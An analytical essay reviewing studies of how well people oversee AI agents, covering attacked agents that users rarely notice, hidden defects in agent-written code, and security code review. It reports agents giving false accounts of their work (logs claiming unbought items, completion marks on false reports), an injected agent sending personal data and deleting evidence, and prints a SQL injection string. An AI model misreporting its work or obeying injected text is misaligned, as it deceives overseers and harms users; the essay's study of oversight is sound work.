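Li and colleagues think that everyone becomes absorbed in the task, and that professionals have an additional weakness. Professionals use their knowledge to judge the agent's output, but trust the process that produced it. For example, a programmer might consider whether the agent's comments on some code are technically sound without wondering whether somebody has tampered with the agent. This differs a little from the idea that experts approve whatever fits a familiar pattern, because the expert may examine the output closely and still miss the problem.

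The explanation is plausible, but the study offers little direct evidence for it. One IT professional missed the alerts because of being "more focused on solving problems", but Li and colleagues found this kind of absorption in everybody. The questionnaire also asked what participants relied on when judging the agent's work. Those who named their own judgement noticed something in 19.6% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for all participants. Evidence that professionals relied more on the agent's output and less on their own judgement would support the explanation, but the paper reports these answers only by type of warning.

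Li and colleagues also point to trust as a factor. Before the tasks, the people who later noticed something rated their trust in AI at 3.68 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.96 for the rest. The paper reports the p-value for this difference as 0.021 in one place and 0.007 in another, both significant by the usual standard. In a second analysis, however, people with low initial trust noticed 8.2% of the time and those with high initial trust 8.3%, and the researchers list initial trust among the factors with no predictive value. The two analyses may cover different participants, since the rates in the second are close to those for the weakest warning alone.

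Even if sceptical people notice more, that can explain the paradox only if professionals were more trusting than others to begin with, and the paper doesn't compare the two groups' trust. Noticing rates differed much more by trust in the agent's work on the task itself, at 23.2% when that trust was low and 7.0% when it was high. But people rated this trust after finishing the task, so spotting a problem may have lowered it.

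The researchers see further support in the results by education level. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for those with less education (p = 0.003). The statistical evidence for this difference is stronger than for the one between professions, though a doctorate in one subject doesn't make someone an expert in another. Participants aged 35 or over also noticed less often than younger ones, and because the researchers tested each factor separately, age could explain some of the apparent effect of education.

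### Testing the 2.8-point gap

The paper includes no significance test for the difference between professionals and others. Readers can make a rough one from the published figures with the standard formula for a 95% interval, which LibreTexts' *Difference of two proportions* explains:

gap ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' noticing rates and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. For the weakest warning, the square root is

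√(0.068 × 0.932/69 + 0.096 × 0.904/114) = 0.041

which is 4.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 8.0, so the interval runs from −10.8 to +5.2 points. Professionals might be much worse than others at noticing these attacks, or they might be better. The ends are approximate, because the formula works best with at least ten people of each kind in each group, and 6.8% of 69 is only about five.

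This calculation treats each person as a single observation, although everyone did three tasks. If the tasks were completely independent, the sample would in effect be three times as large, and the interval would narrow to between −7.5 and +1.8 points. They probably weren't independent. If they had been, about 107 people should have noticed something at least once, but only 85 did, so some people were apparently more observant than others throughout. A proper interval would therefore fall between the two, and both include zero.

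Li and colleagues stress that professionals did worse under every warning, but three separate comparisons would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time if there were no real difference. If we combine the three and generously assume that tasks were independent, the gap is −3.1 points, with an interval from −7.1 to +1.0.

An experiment would have to be far bigger to settle the matter. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the formula for the number of people needed in each group:

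n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the HAT-Lab rates, this comes to

n = 7.84 × 0.150 / 0.028² ≈ 1,500

Each group would need about 1,500 people doing one task each. If everyone did three tasks, 500 people per group might be enough, but only if the tasks were independent.

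The result is still informative about large effects. If professionals had noticed three times as many problems as other people, their rate with the weakest warning would have been near 29%, far outside the range consistent with these data. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that working in IT gives no great advantage on tasks like these, and weak evidence that it is a handicap. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a laboratory study of 36 programmers, suggests that programming proficiency does help.

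### Who counted as a professional

The results table includes 119 professionals, the same as the number of participants who gave IT or technical work as their occupation. The 53 participants in business and finance and the 24 in healthcare therefore seem to have counted as general users, whatever their task. A web developer who checked the medical report would have counted as a professional, but a nurse would not.

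Only two of the nine tasks, both involving code, were in the IT workers' own field. In the other seven, they had no obvious professional knowledge of the subject. They may have understood software better than most people, but they were lay users in tasks like ranking job candidates or reading a depression score.

The other group in those tasks may not have been lay users either. Li and colleagues strongly recommended the code tasks to technical professionals and to people with more than three years of coding experience. According to an appendix, they gave the whole set, which also includes the medical report, to participants with relevant backgrounds, although they describe the choice of set as random in the main text. Some of the "general users" who outperformed the professionals on code could have been experienced programmers with a different job title, or computer science students.

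The code results probably also rest on very few people. The table doesn't give group sizes for them, but 8.1% and 13.5% would match 3 and 5 people out of 37, and 9.1% would match 2 professionals out of 22. If so, the paper's most striking result, 0.0% of professionals against 8.1% of other users, means that three people noticed the malicious package and none of them was a professional. That split would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

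Li and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they defined experts mainly by technical background, and they leave open whether the paradox holds in medicine, human resources or finance. The other limitations they list are that they did not follow people over time and that the attacks did not adapt to individual users. The limitations and appendices do not cover the statistical uncertainty of the gap or the conflicting group sizes.

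### What the questions could measure

Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure false alarms, and the general users may just have been more willing to call something unusual. Similarly, a warning dialog that appears at a suspicious moment may help people find the fault or just lead them to answer "yes" afterwards.

When noticing rates are this low, false alarms can be common enough to matter. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) showed people brief displays of shapes and then asked if they had noticed anything unusual. In one experiment, 7.2% of those who had been shown nothing unusual said yes. If HAT-Lab's participants had answered "yes" or "unsure" that often about an uncompromised agent, the 8.6% noticing rate would imply a d′ of only about 0.1. Their actual false-alarm rate could be quite different,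 because judging an agent's work is a very different task from viewing brief displays of shapes.

People can also fail to report things they perceived. In another of Nartker and colleagues' experiments, participants who denied noticing an extra line still picked the correct side of the display 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Professionals who are used to AI systems making odd mistakes might see a strange spelling and not think it worth mentioning. They would then score lower than others because they had a higher threshold for reporting, even if they were just as able to detect the problem.

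The order of HAT-Lab's questions may also have raised the noticing rates in later tasks, probably in both groups. In the sample questionnaire for the cover letter task, participants first say whether they noticed anything, then learn that one letter had been manipulated and rate how serious that is. Anyone who read this before answering about the next task had good reason to become suspicious.

Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could identify problems with AI, but with the weakest warning only 2.7% correctly identified an attack. These figures should be compared with care because they concern different abilities. Someone can be good at spotting wrong answers, which is roughly what the confidence question was about, without being able to explain how an attacker compromised an agent. Better evidence of poor self-knowledge is that confidence did not predict noticing.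 Among participants with low confidence, 8.9% noticed something, compared with 8.0% of those with high confidence, a difference well within chance. The paper doesn't break confidence down by profession, so it is unclear which group was better calibrated.

Participants in HAT-Lab were also never asked to approve or refuse an action. The email agent, for example, sent the personal data and deleted the evidence without asking. An approval prompt would have paused the agent before it sent the message, and might have shown the recipient and the contents. In that respect a prompt is more like the interrupting dialog than the notice at the start. The 22.2% of problems that professionals noticed with the dialog may therefore be a better guide than the 6.8% to how they would handle prompts, though only 21 professionals saw the dialog.

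## Laboratory studies of people checking an agent's work

Technical professionals in HAT-Lab noticed no more problems than other users, but most of their tasks were outside their profession. Skill seems to matter more when people check work in a field they know. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes, and the more proficient programmers fixed more of those mistakes.

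### Programmers checking an agent's code

Each participant had the agent write six short Python functions, of the kind a gym might use to manage classes and members. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a written requirement but passed the check. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They handed in each function once it passed the check and they were satisfied with it. The instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functionality.

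One task called for a function that totals what each member owes from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If the gym charged a member $50 and then refunded it, the function returned $50 instead of zero. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the mistake, because the function handled cancellations correctly. Participants had to test a charge and an equal refund, or spot the error by reading the code.

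Some defects were much easier to find than others:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average time | Average confidence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min | 4.50 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min | 3.83 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min | 4.27 |
| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min | 4.00 |
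| Attendance | Drops members who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min | 4.08 |
| Class times | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min | 4.08 |

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Those who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 16.7%, intermediates 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The rank correlation between proficiency and success was 0.34 (p = 0.041), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

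There were few people at either end of this trend. The six beginners fixed 2 of 12 defects (17%), and the seven advanced programmers fixed 8 of 14 (57%). The 95% interval for this 40-point gap, calculated with the formula used for HAT-Lab, is about 7 to 74 points if each defect counts as a separate observation, and −7 to 88 points if each person counts once.

Every participant had to know basic Python, so even the beginners were not lay users. People who cannot program would probably do worse on most of these tasks, but some of the defects take more knowledge of the subject than of Python to find. For example, an accountant who had never programmed might well think of testing a refund.

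In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than rely on the automatic check, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a wrong total. In five of those they didn't see what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. The paper doesn't break these steps down by proficiency, so it's unclear whether better programmers chose better tests, read the results more carefully or were better at repairs.

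The overall rate of 39% may be higher than reviewers would achieve at work. Four of the six tasks contained some kind of fault, and participants saw how their solutions had performed after three tasks. Few reviewers get feedback this quickly. The share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 27.8% before the feedback to 51.4% after it.

Visible failures may also have made participants more alert, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence because only six people had a correct task in between. The paper also doesn't report how often participants doubted or changed correct code.

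### Does taking longer help?

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. These times cover the whole task, and participants who found the defect also had to fix it and test the code again. The difference therefore doesn't show whether slower review catches more defects.

The comparison between tasks doesn't suggest that time was decisive. Participants took longer over class times than over billing, yet one person fixed the class-times defect and nine fixed the billing defect. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time when they fixed a defect and 43% when they missed it, which is a better sign that thinking helped. They may have been reading or reasoning during those pauses, although they could also have been working out a repair.

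In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made decisions after receiving recommendations from an AI system. When their trust rose above 8 out of 10, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the recommendation before they could answer. The pause reduced over-reliance and made their final decisions more accurate. Because the experiment imposed the wait, it is better evidence that extra time helps than a correlation would be. However, the decisions were short, and ten seconds might do little for someone reading code.

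*Looks Fine to Me* doesn't report time by proficiency, so it cannot show whether skilled programmers review faster than beginners.

### Confidence in faulty code

When participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect than when they missed it (4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the last three). Seeing their earlier results did not significantly change their confidence.

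The researchers also note that less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. That would make beginners the most overconfident, since they fixed one defect in six while programmers fixed more than half. The paper does not report confidence ratings by proficiency, so the size of this difference is unknown.

People had a better sense of how carefully they had checked. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Among the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the difference was 0.93 points. Asking reviewers what they checked might therefore reveal more than asking how sure they are.

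A larger experiment found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. One function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a set distance. A faulty assertion for it compares only numbers with different values, so it goes wrong when the same number appears twice.

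The programmers caught 49% of incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged 26% of correct ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions. Their d′ of about 0.6 is low for people working in their own field, though they had to judge the logic by reading it and had less time than a full code review would take.

Explanations written by a language model did not help overall. People judged less accurately with poor explanations, which were wrong or gave too much or too little information, than with good ones. Poor explanations also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. A poor explanation in an approval prompt could have the same effects.

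### Data scientists, other professionals and a misleading result

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University tested people with a wider range of skill on a bigger task. The 20 participants were data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers from a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using the same agent. The researchers told them in the instructions that the dataset did not record who had left.

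The agent tended to get around this gap by inventing a rule for marking some employees as leavers, then training a model to predict those marks from the same information. This made the result meaningless. For example, if the rule marks anyone who works many evenings and meets few colleagues, a model trained on data about evening work and meetings will soon rediscover the rule. Its accuracy will be above 90%, though it has learned nothing about who actually leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage, because the answer has leaked into the information used to predict it.

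Ma and colleagues defined expertise by self-reported experience in seven data-science skills rather than by job title. The eight experts were five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer. The 12 novices included all five designers.

| Outcome | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Ran the full analysis and showed example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
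| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Label leakage, among people who built a model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The validity score reflects how well the finished analysis handled the missing data, label leakage and similar problems. The understanding score is based on what people could say about their own work, such as which information their model used. Experts scored more than twice as high as novices on average, but three of the eight experts scored zero. With so few people, the 95% interval for the 29-point difference runs from about −9 to 67 points, calculated from the published averages and spreads.

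None of the 11 people whose models had label leakage noticed it. The only two participants who recognized or deliberately avoided the problem were data scientists. Two novices also built models without leakage, but no novice showed awareness of the issue. Most experts who built a model missed the leakage, even though near-perfect accuracy at predicting human behaviour should have looked suspicious to them.

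Expertise made more difference to how people worked. Experts more often explored the data themselves and questioned the agent's assumptions, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted the agent's output. Everyone had 30 minutes, so people who worked carefully tended to finish less. The analyses of the seven people who understood their work best were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other 11. One data scientist scored 100% for understanding but 12.5% for completeness, while two designers completed analyses that they could not explain.

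Afterwards, the participants worked without AI to review a plan and an analysis in which the researchers had planted a total of eight errors. Fourteen of the 20 noticed that the work excluded employees who never used a product, although the aim was to find out who was using it. Nobody noticed that the code did not do what the accompanying text described. Nobody pointed out that the results showed practically no relationship between the variables, which the write-up did not mention.

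Ma and colleagues report these catches for all 20 people together, so most of the results can't show whether experts did better than novices. The last two errors are an exception, because if nobody caught them, the eight experts had no advantage on those errors. To find either one, a reviewer had to compare a claim with the evidence behind it. Reviewers must do the same when the agent describes its own action in an approval prompt.

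People who were more comfortable delegating to AI before the session felt more confident in their results afterwards (correlation 0.68), but their results were no more complete or valid.

### Finding errors in a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three web-agent studies that used everyday questions, such as whether annual passes to an aquarium are cheaper than daily tickets. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

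In the first study, people ran the agent themselves and often missed small errors that changed the answer. In six attempts at the aquarium question, the agent could not find a child's ticket price, so it guessed. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In a food-ordering task, the agent's log showed three items added to the basket. The participant believed it, but only two were there.

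The second study compared three ways of summarizing what an agent had done. People identified 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different questions for each type of summary, so the comparison is rough. Several people accepted wrong answers because the agent's overall approach seemed reasonable, even though the details were wrong.

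For the third study, the researchers built a new display that showed the requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the agent's log. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the standard log and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The first two rows of the table below are calculated from the published averages.

| Measure | Standard log | New display |
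|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average time when missing an error | 252 s | 234 s |
| Confidence when missing an error (of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

With the new display, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two answers out of 48, because people wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. The share of errors they caught did not change. People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the new display, although the 95% interval includes zero time saved.

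More worryingly, low confidence stopped being a useful warning with the new display. With the standard log, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, but with the new display that difference disappeared. People who missed errors were more confident with the new display than with the standard log, though the 95% interval for this rise only just excludes zero. The new display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent reported as complete, even if the report was false, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect these marks contributed.

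These times also help with the question that *Looks Fine to Me* left open. Timing here ended when people gave their verdict, and nobody had to repair anything. People who caught errors took hardly longer than people who missed them. This is consistent with much of the five-minute difference among programmers being repair time, although a soft limit of five minutes per question may have kept the web-agent times close together.

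### Everyday tasks on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied 22 adults recruited through social media and word of mouth. The study used tasks like shopping on imitation websites, each with a manipulative design feature such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. Participants did eight tasks themselves. For eight others, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, and could let it continue or stop it.

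Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so the figures for individual tasks are imprecise.

Some of the improvement probably came from the agent. In tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. In those 11 tasks, a supervisor only had to accept a good choice, and people overseeing the agent avoided the manipulation 98% of the time. In the other five, they avoided it only 54% of the time, which was still more than the 33% for people working alone. If Operator behaved the same way in the recorded runs, these five tasks are the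 study's closest equivalent to an approval prompt.

People who oversaw the agent were slightly less likely to report noticing a manipulation. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Others did not identify the manipulation but stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Every website contained a manipulation, so the study could not measure how often people would have stopped a harmless task for the same reason. It also did not compare people by expertise.

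### Skill in the field and familiarity with agents

*Looks Fine to Me* found that success increased with proficiency in Python, but found no relationship with experience of AI agents (p > 0.48). This suggests that a company looking for good reviewers should choose people who know the field over people who use agents a lot.

A sample of 36 is too small to rule out a moderate effect of agent experience. The plausible range for the correlation is about −0.2 to 0.4 for agent experience and about 0 to 0.6 for proficiency in the field. These ranges overlap a good deal, so the data do not prove that proficiency matters more than experience.

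Still, experience with agents may not be enough. All of the participants in the web-agent studies had it, and in the third study they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Frequent use gives people practice at delegating, but they don't necessarily learn how agents fail, since most delegated tasks may turn out well enough that nobody checks them afterward.

Experts who are used to agents may also delegate more to them. In the study by Ma and colleagues, people with more data-science expertise tended to be more comfortable delegating (correlation 0.51). One senior data scientist split the work among three additional agents and read none of their intermediate steps, explaining, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." He then ran out of time to review the result, so he never used his expertise to check the agents' work.

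However, that study cannot separate the two kinds of experience, because its expertise score included how often people used AI for data-science tasks. Separating them would require both skilled programmers who are new to agents and heavy users of agents who barely program, and none of these studies recruited both groups.

### From finished work to a single approval

Reviewers of finished work can test it. Programmers found nearly all of the silent defects they fixed by running a relevant test, such as a charge with a refund. Someone approving a payment or a deletion usually cannot test it beforehand, so skill at designing tests, which may explain much of advanced programmers' advantage over beginners, would help less.

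The time spent on each review also differed. Participants spent six to ten minutes on a typical function and about four minutes on a web agent's answer, but in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision on an approval prompt took 16 to 39 seconds. An expert who needs several minutes to find a fault might have no advantage in half a minute, unless experts recognize that kind of fault at once.

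Approval is easier in one respect, because a reviewer can refuse without knowing how to fix the problem. The programmers who recognized a silent defect but failed to fix it would have succeeded if they had only needed to refuse. Programming skill could therefore matter less for approvals than the difference between 16.7% and 57.1% suggests.

The wrong answers in these studies also differ from many harmful actions because they are wrong no matter who asked. Code that ignores refunds would be a mistake for any user, but sending the file of invoice rows was wrong only because the user had restricted what the agent could send.

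Checking a plan before the agent carries it out falls between the two situations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested people who reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for writing tasks. They were generally less accurate when the work contained planted errors, much like the programmers who judged assertions.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approval in advance more directly. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve or refuse each action. They blocked about 60% of the actions that overreached, as calculated from the published counts.

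Another group first set standing rules to allow, forbid or be asked about categories of action such as spending money or deleting something. They mostly chose to be asked. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had approved 133 of the 148 that went through. Fewer prompts did not make these lay users more careful. Yan did not test experts, so their catch rate on the same actions is unknown.

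## Programming skill versus security knowledge in experiments with developers

In the laboratory, good programmers fixed more of the hidden mistakes in an agent's code than beginners did. Those mistakes, such as ignoring refunds, gave ordinary users wrong results. Code with a security vulnerability can give every ordinary user the right result and do harm only when somebody exploits it, so a programmer who is good at spotting wrong results may still overlook the vulnerability.

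A company might therefore want a security engineer, not just a good programmer, to approve its agents' changes to software. None of the experiments below directly compares security engineers with good programmers. Researchers have recruited developers, asked about their programming and security experience, and looked at who overlooked vulnerabilities. In most of the recent studies, participants wrote code with an AI assistant and never approved an agent's action. Experiments on code review, in which one developer checks another's changes before they go live, are more similar to approving an agent's changes.

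### What a reviewer has to recognise

SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases, is one of the best-known vulnerabilities. Suppose a program looks up employees by sending the database a request for the person whose ID is 'E417'. The programmer wrote the fixed part of the request, and the program inserts the user's input between the quotation marks. If someone types X' OR '1'='1 instead of an ID, the quotation mark after the X ends the ID early, and the database reads the rest as part of the request. It then looks for employees whose ID is X or for whom 1 equals 1, a condition that matches every employee.

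Nothing goes wrong when people type real IDs, so ordinary tests pass. To see the danger, a reviewer has to consider what an attacker might type and know that the database doesn't distinguish pasted text from the programmer's own instructions. The vendor's note in the invoice case worked in a similar way, because the agent obeyed text it was only supposed to read.

### Planted vulnerabilities in code review

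In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The instructions did not mention security. Eighty reviewers had code with a SQL injection flaw, and 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 had code that accepted an amount without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. Only 14 (21%) noticed this flaw.

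Both flaws come from trusting what users type, and neither takes deep security expertise to fix. But SQL injection is a textbook example, and many who caught it said it was common or that they had seen it before. They seem to have recognised the pattern, which does not help with an unfamiliar flaw that has the same cause.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Twenty more people found their flaw, and 60 never did. Some of the 20 might have found it on a second look even without the warning.

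A later experiment avoids that problem by assigning the instructions at random. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers 160 lines of website registration code with two vulnerabilities. When the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. One group received no special instructions, while another learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a software vulnerability.

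| Planted flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found when told about security |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%), including second looks |
| Unchecked amount (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%), including second looks |
| Password in the error log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

In the 2022 experiment, the instruction raised the catch rate by 43 percentage points for the logged password (95% interval of about 27 to 60) and by 40 points for MD5 (19 to 60). Braz and colleagues describe detection as "eight times" more likely with the instruction, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share of reviewers who found MD5 roughly tripled.

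Two more groups received the same instruction plus a checklist, which had either 22 general items or seven items that all applied to this code. Both checklists included items pointing to the two flaws, but neither significantly improved on the instruction alone. Some reviewers admitted that they ignored the checklist or read it only after they had finished.

The reasons reviewers gave for missing flaws suggest that an instruction to look for security faults can direct their attention without telling them which methods attackers have already broken. Reviewers who had heard nothing about security most often said they missed the logged password because they were concentrating on something else, such as whether the code was readable. Those who were looking for security faults and still missed MD5 most often said they did not know enough. One reviewer with a checklist had considered MD5 and judged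 it a good choice.

In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021), freelance developers made a judgement closer to an approval. They reviewed insecure password-storage code, and almost half wanted to release it. Mentioning security to half of the participants significantly increased their awareness of the problem. The freelancers had said they felt responsible for security, but this evidently did not make them look for it.

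What reviewers can do with the code also affects what they notice. In *Write, Read, or Fix?*, Fulton, Lewis and colleagues (2024) had 112 Python programmers write encryption code, comment on faulty code they could only read, or repair the faulty code with the help of tests. None of the planted vulnerabilities made a test fail. Programmers who could run the tests tended to focus on passing them. They identified a much narrower range of vulnerabilities than those who could only read the code, and spent less time on the study. Someone answering an approval prompt usually can't run anything, which makes billing errors harder to find but may matter less for finding security flaws.

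### Which reviewers found more?

In the 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues also planted an ordinary programming bug in the same code as the vulnerability, which allows a direct test of whether general reviewing skill carries over to security. About half of the reviewers found the bug. After allowing for background, their odds of finding the vulnerability were about 1.4 times those of the other reviewers, but the 95% interval, calculated from the published regression, runs from about 0.5 to 4.2. That range is too wide to show whether the two skills go together.

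Neither years of professional experience nor saying that one's job included looking for vulnerabilities significantly predicted success in either experiment. The latter is the closest measure these studies have to a security credential. Developers who often reviewed code were more successful in 2021, but this result did not recur in 2022.

The most consistent predictor was whether developers said they actively thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Those who did were more likely to find the planted flaw in 2021 and the logged password in 2022, but not MD5. Each regression included around 20 traits that overlap considerably, so it could easily have missed a real effect of training or job role. When traits were considered one at a time, developers who had taken security courses were more likely to find SQL injection, and those whose job included security were more likely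 to find MD5.

Security engineers took part only in the preparations for the 2022 experiment, when two of them, with five and two years in the profession, tested the task. Both found both flaws. They knew that it was a security review and had the longer checklist, although the researchers asked them to read the code first. Only 46% of the ordinary developers who knew to look for security faults found the logged password, so at most 46% found both flaws. The chance that two such developers picked at random would both find both flaws is therefore at most about one in five. This hints that security engineers do better, but two people are too few to show by how much.

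Few of these studies report review times. In the 2022 experiment, reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the logged password, but review time had no significant link to finding the MD5 problem. This fits the reasons reviewers gave, since reading for longer can reveal a password in a log but not that MD5 is unsafe.

### Two kinds of experience when writing with AI

The clearest attempt to separate programming experience from security experience is a study of developers writing code. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 freelance developers to build part of a website where users register, log in and manage a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. All could consult other sources and were asked to pay attention to security.

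The researchers scored each working solution from 0 to 5, with one point for storing passwords safely and one for each of four common vulnerabilities it avoided, including SQL injection. The 138 people whose code worked scored about 2 on average. They took 144 minutes on average, with no significant difference between the three groups.

The paper gives two slightly different odds ratios for each effect, one in the text and one in a table. A ratio above 1 means that people with more of that experience had higher odds of passing a security check.

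| Type of experience | Odds ratio in the table (95% interval) | Odds ratio in the text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, per standard deviation (about five years) | 1.23 (1.05 to 1.45) | 1.43 (1.14 to 1.81) |
| Any security experience, compared with none | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.10) | 0.75 (0.55 to 1.01) |

Programming experience helped slightly. For someone with an average score, five more years would add between a quarter and just under half a point out of 5. The correlation between experience and score was 0.2, so experience accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

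People with security experience averaged 1.95, slightly lower than the 2.20 for people without it. The difference could be due to chance, as its interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.1. Nearly all of it comes from people who used the paid version of Gemini, among whom those with security experience averaged 2.00 and those without averaged 2.68. Without AI, the two groups scored almost exactly the same.

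Jost and colleagues suggest that people with a security background may have been overconfident, or that those without one may have relied more on Gemini's advice. The researchers worked from the submitted code and a survey, so they could not verify how people's prompts affected the scores.

This study does not rule out that security engineers do better than other developers. It counted even a single course or a hobby project as security experience, and only ten of the 159 participants had worked at a company in the security field. The analysis also held people's confidence in their own security skills constant. If experience makes people both more skilled and more confident, that adjustment could hide some of the benefit of experience.

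The individual flaws show the same pattern as the review experiments. Developers with years of experience and an explicit request for secure code still protected mainly against the best-known attack, SQL injection. About 14% of the working solutions were open to it, while about 95% were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Only four participants mentioned doing anything to prevent cross-site request forgery.

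They were also too confident. All three groups rated the security of their own code between 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7 on average, although the average solution failed three of the five checks.

### Knowledge that stays unused

People who know about security do not always apply that knowledge when they work with an AI assistant. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Gemini. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request, even though they had just discussed it. Two caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned.

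One engineer was working on a feature for updating user profiles. The assistant's code took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could change the ID and edit somebody else's profile. She saw this at once. The other engineer fixed the fault he had been given and then asked the assistant whether there were any further security concerns. Its answer covered attacks that flood a service with traffic, which he admitted he had not thought of.

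Bappy and colleagues note that the two successful participants differed in seniority and in whether they had entered the profession before AI assistants became common, and conclude that neither factor is a reliable guide to who will work securely. That is a reasonable warning against choosing reviewers by seniority alone, but the evidence is thin. One had two years of experience and the other three, nobody in the study had more than five, and two successes are too few to reveal a pattern. They also reached their answers in different ways, since she had to understand the code to catch the problem and he needed only the habit of asking.

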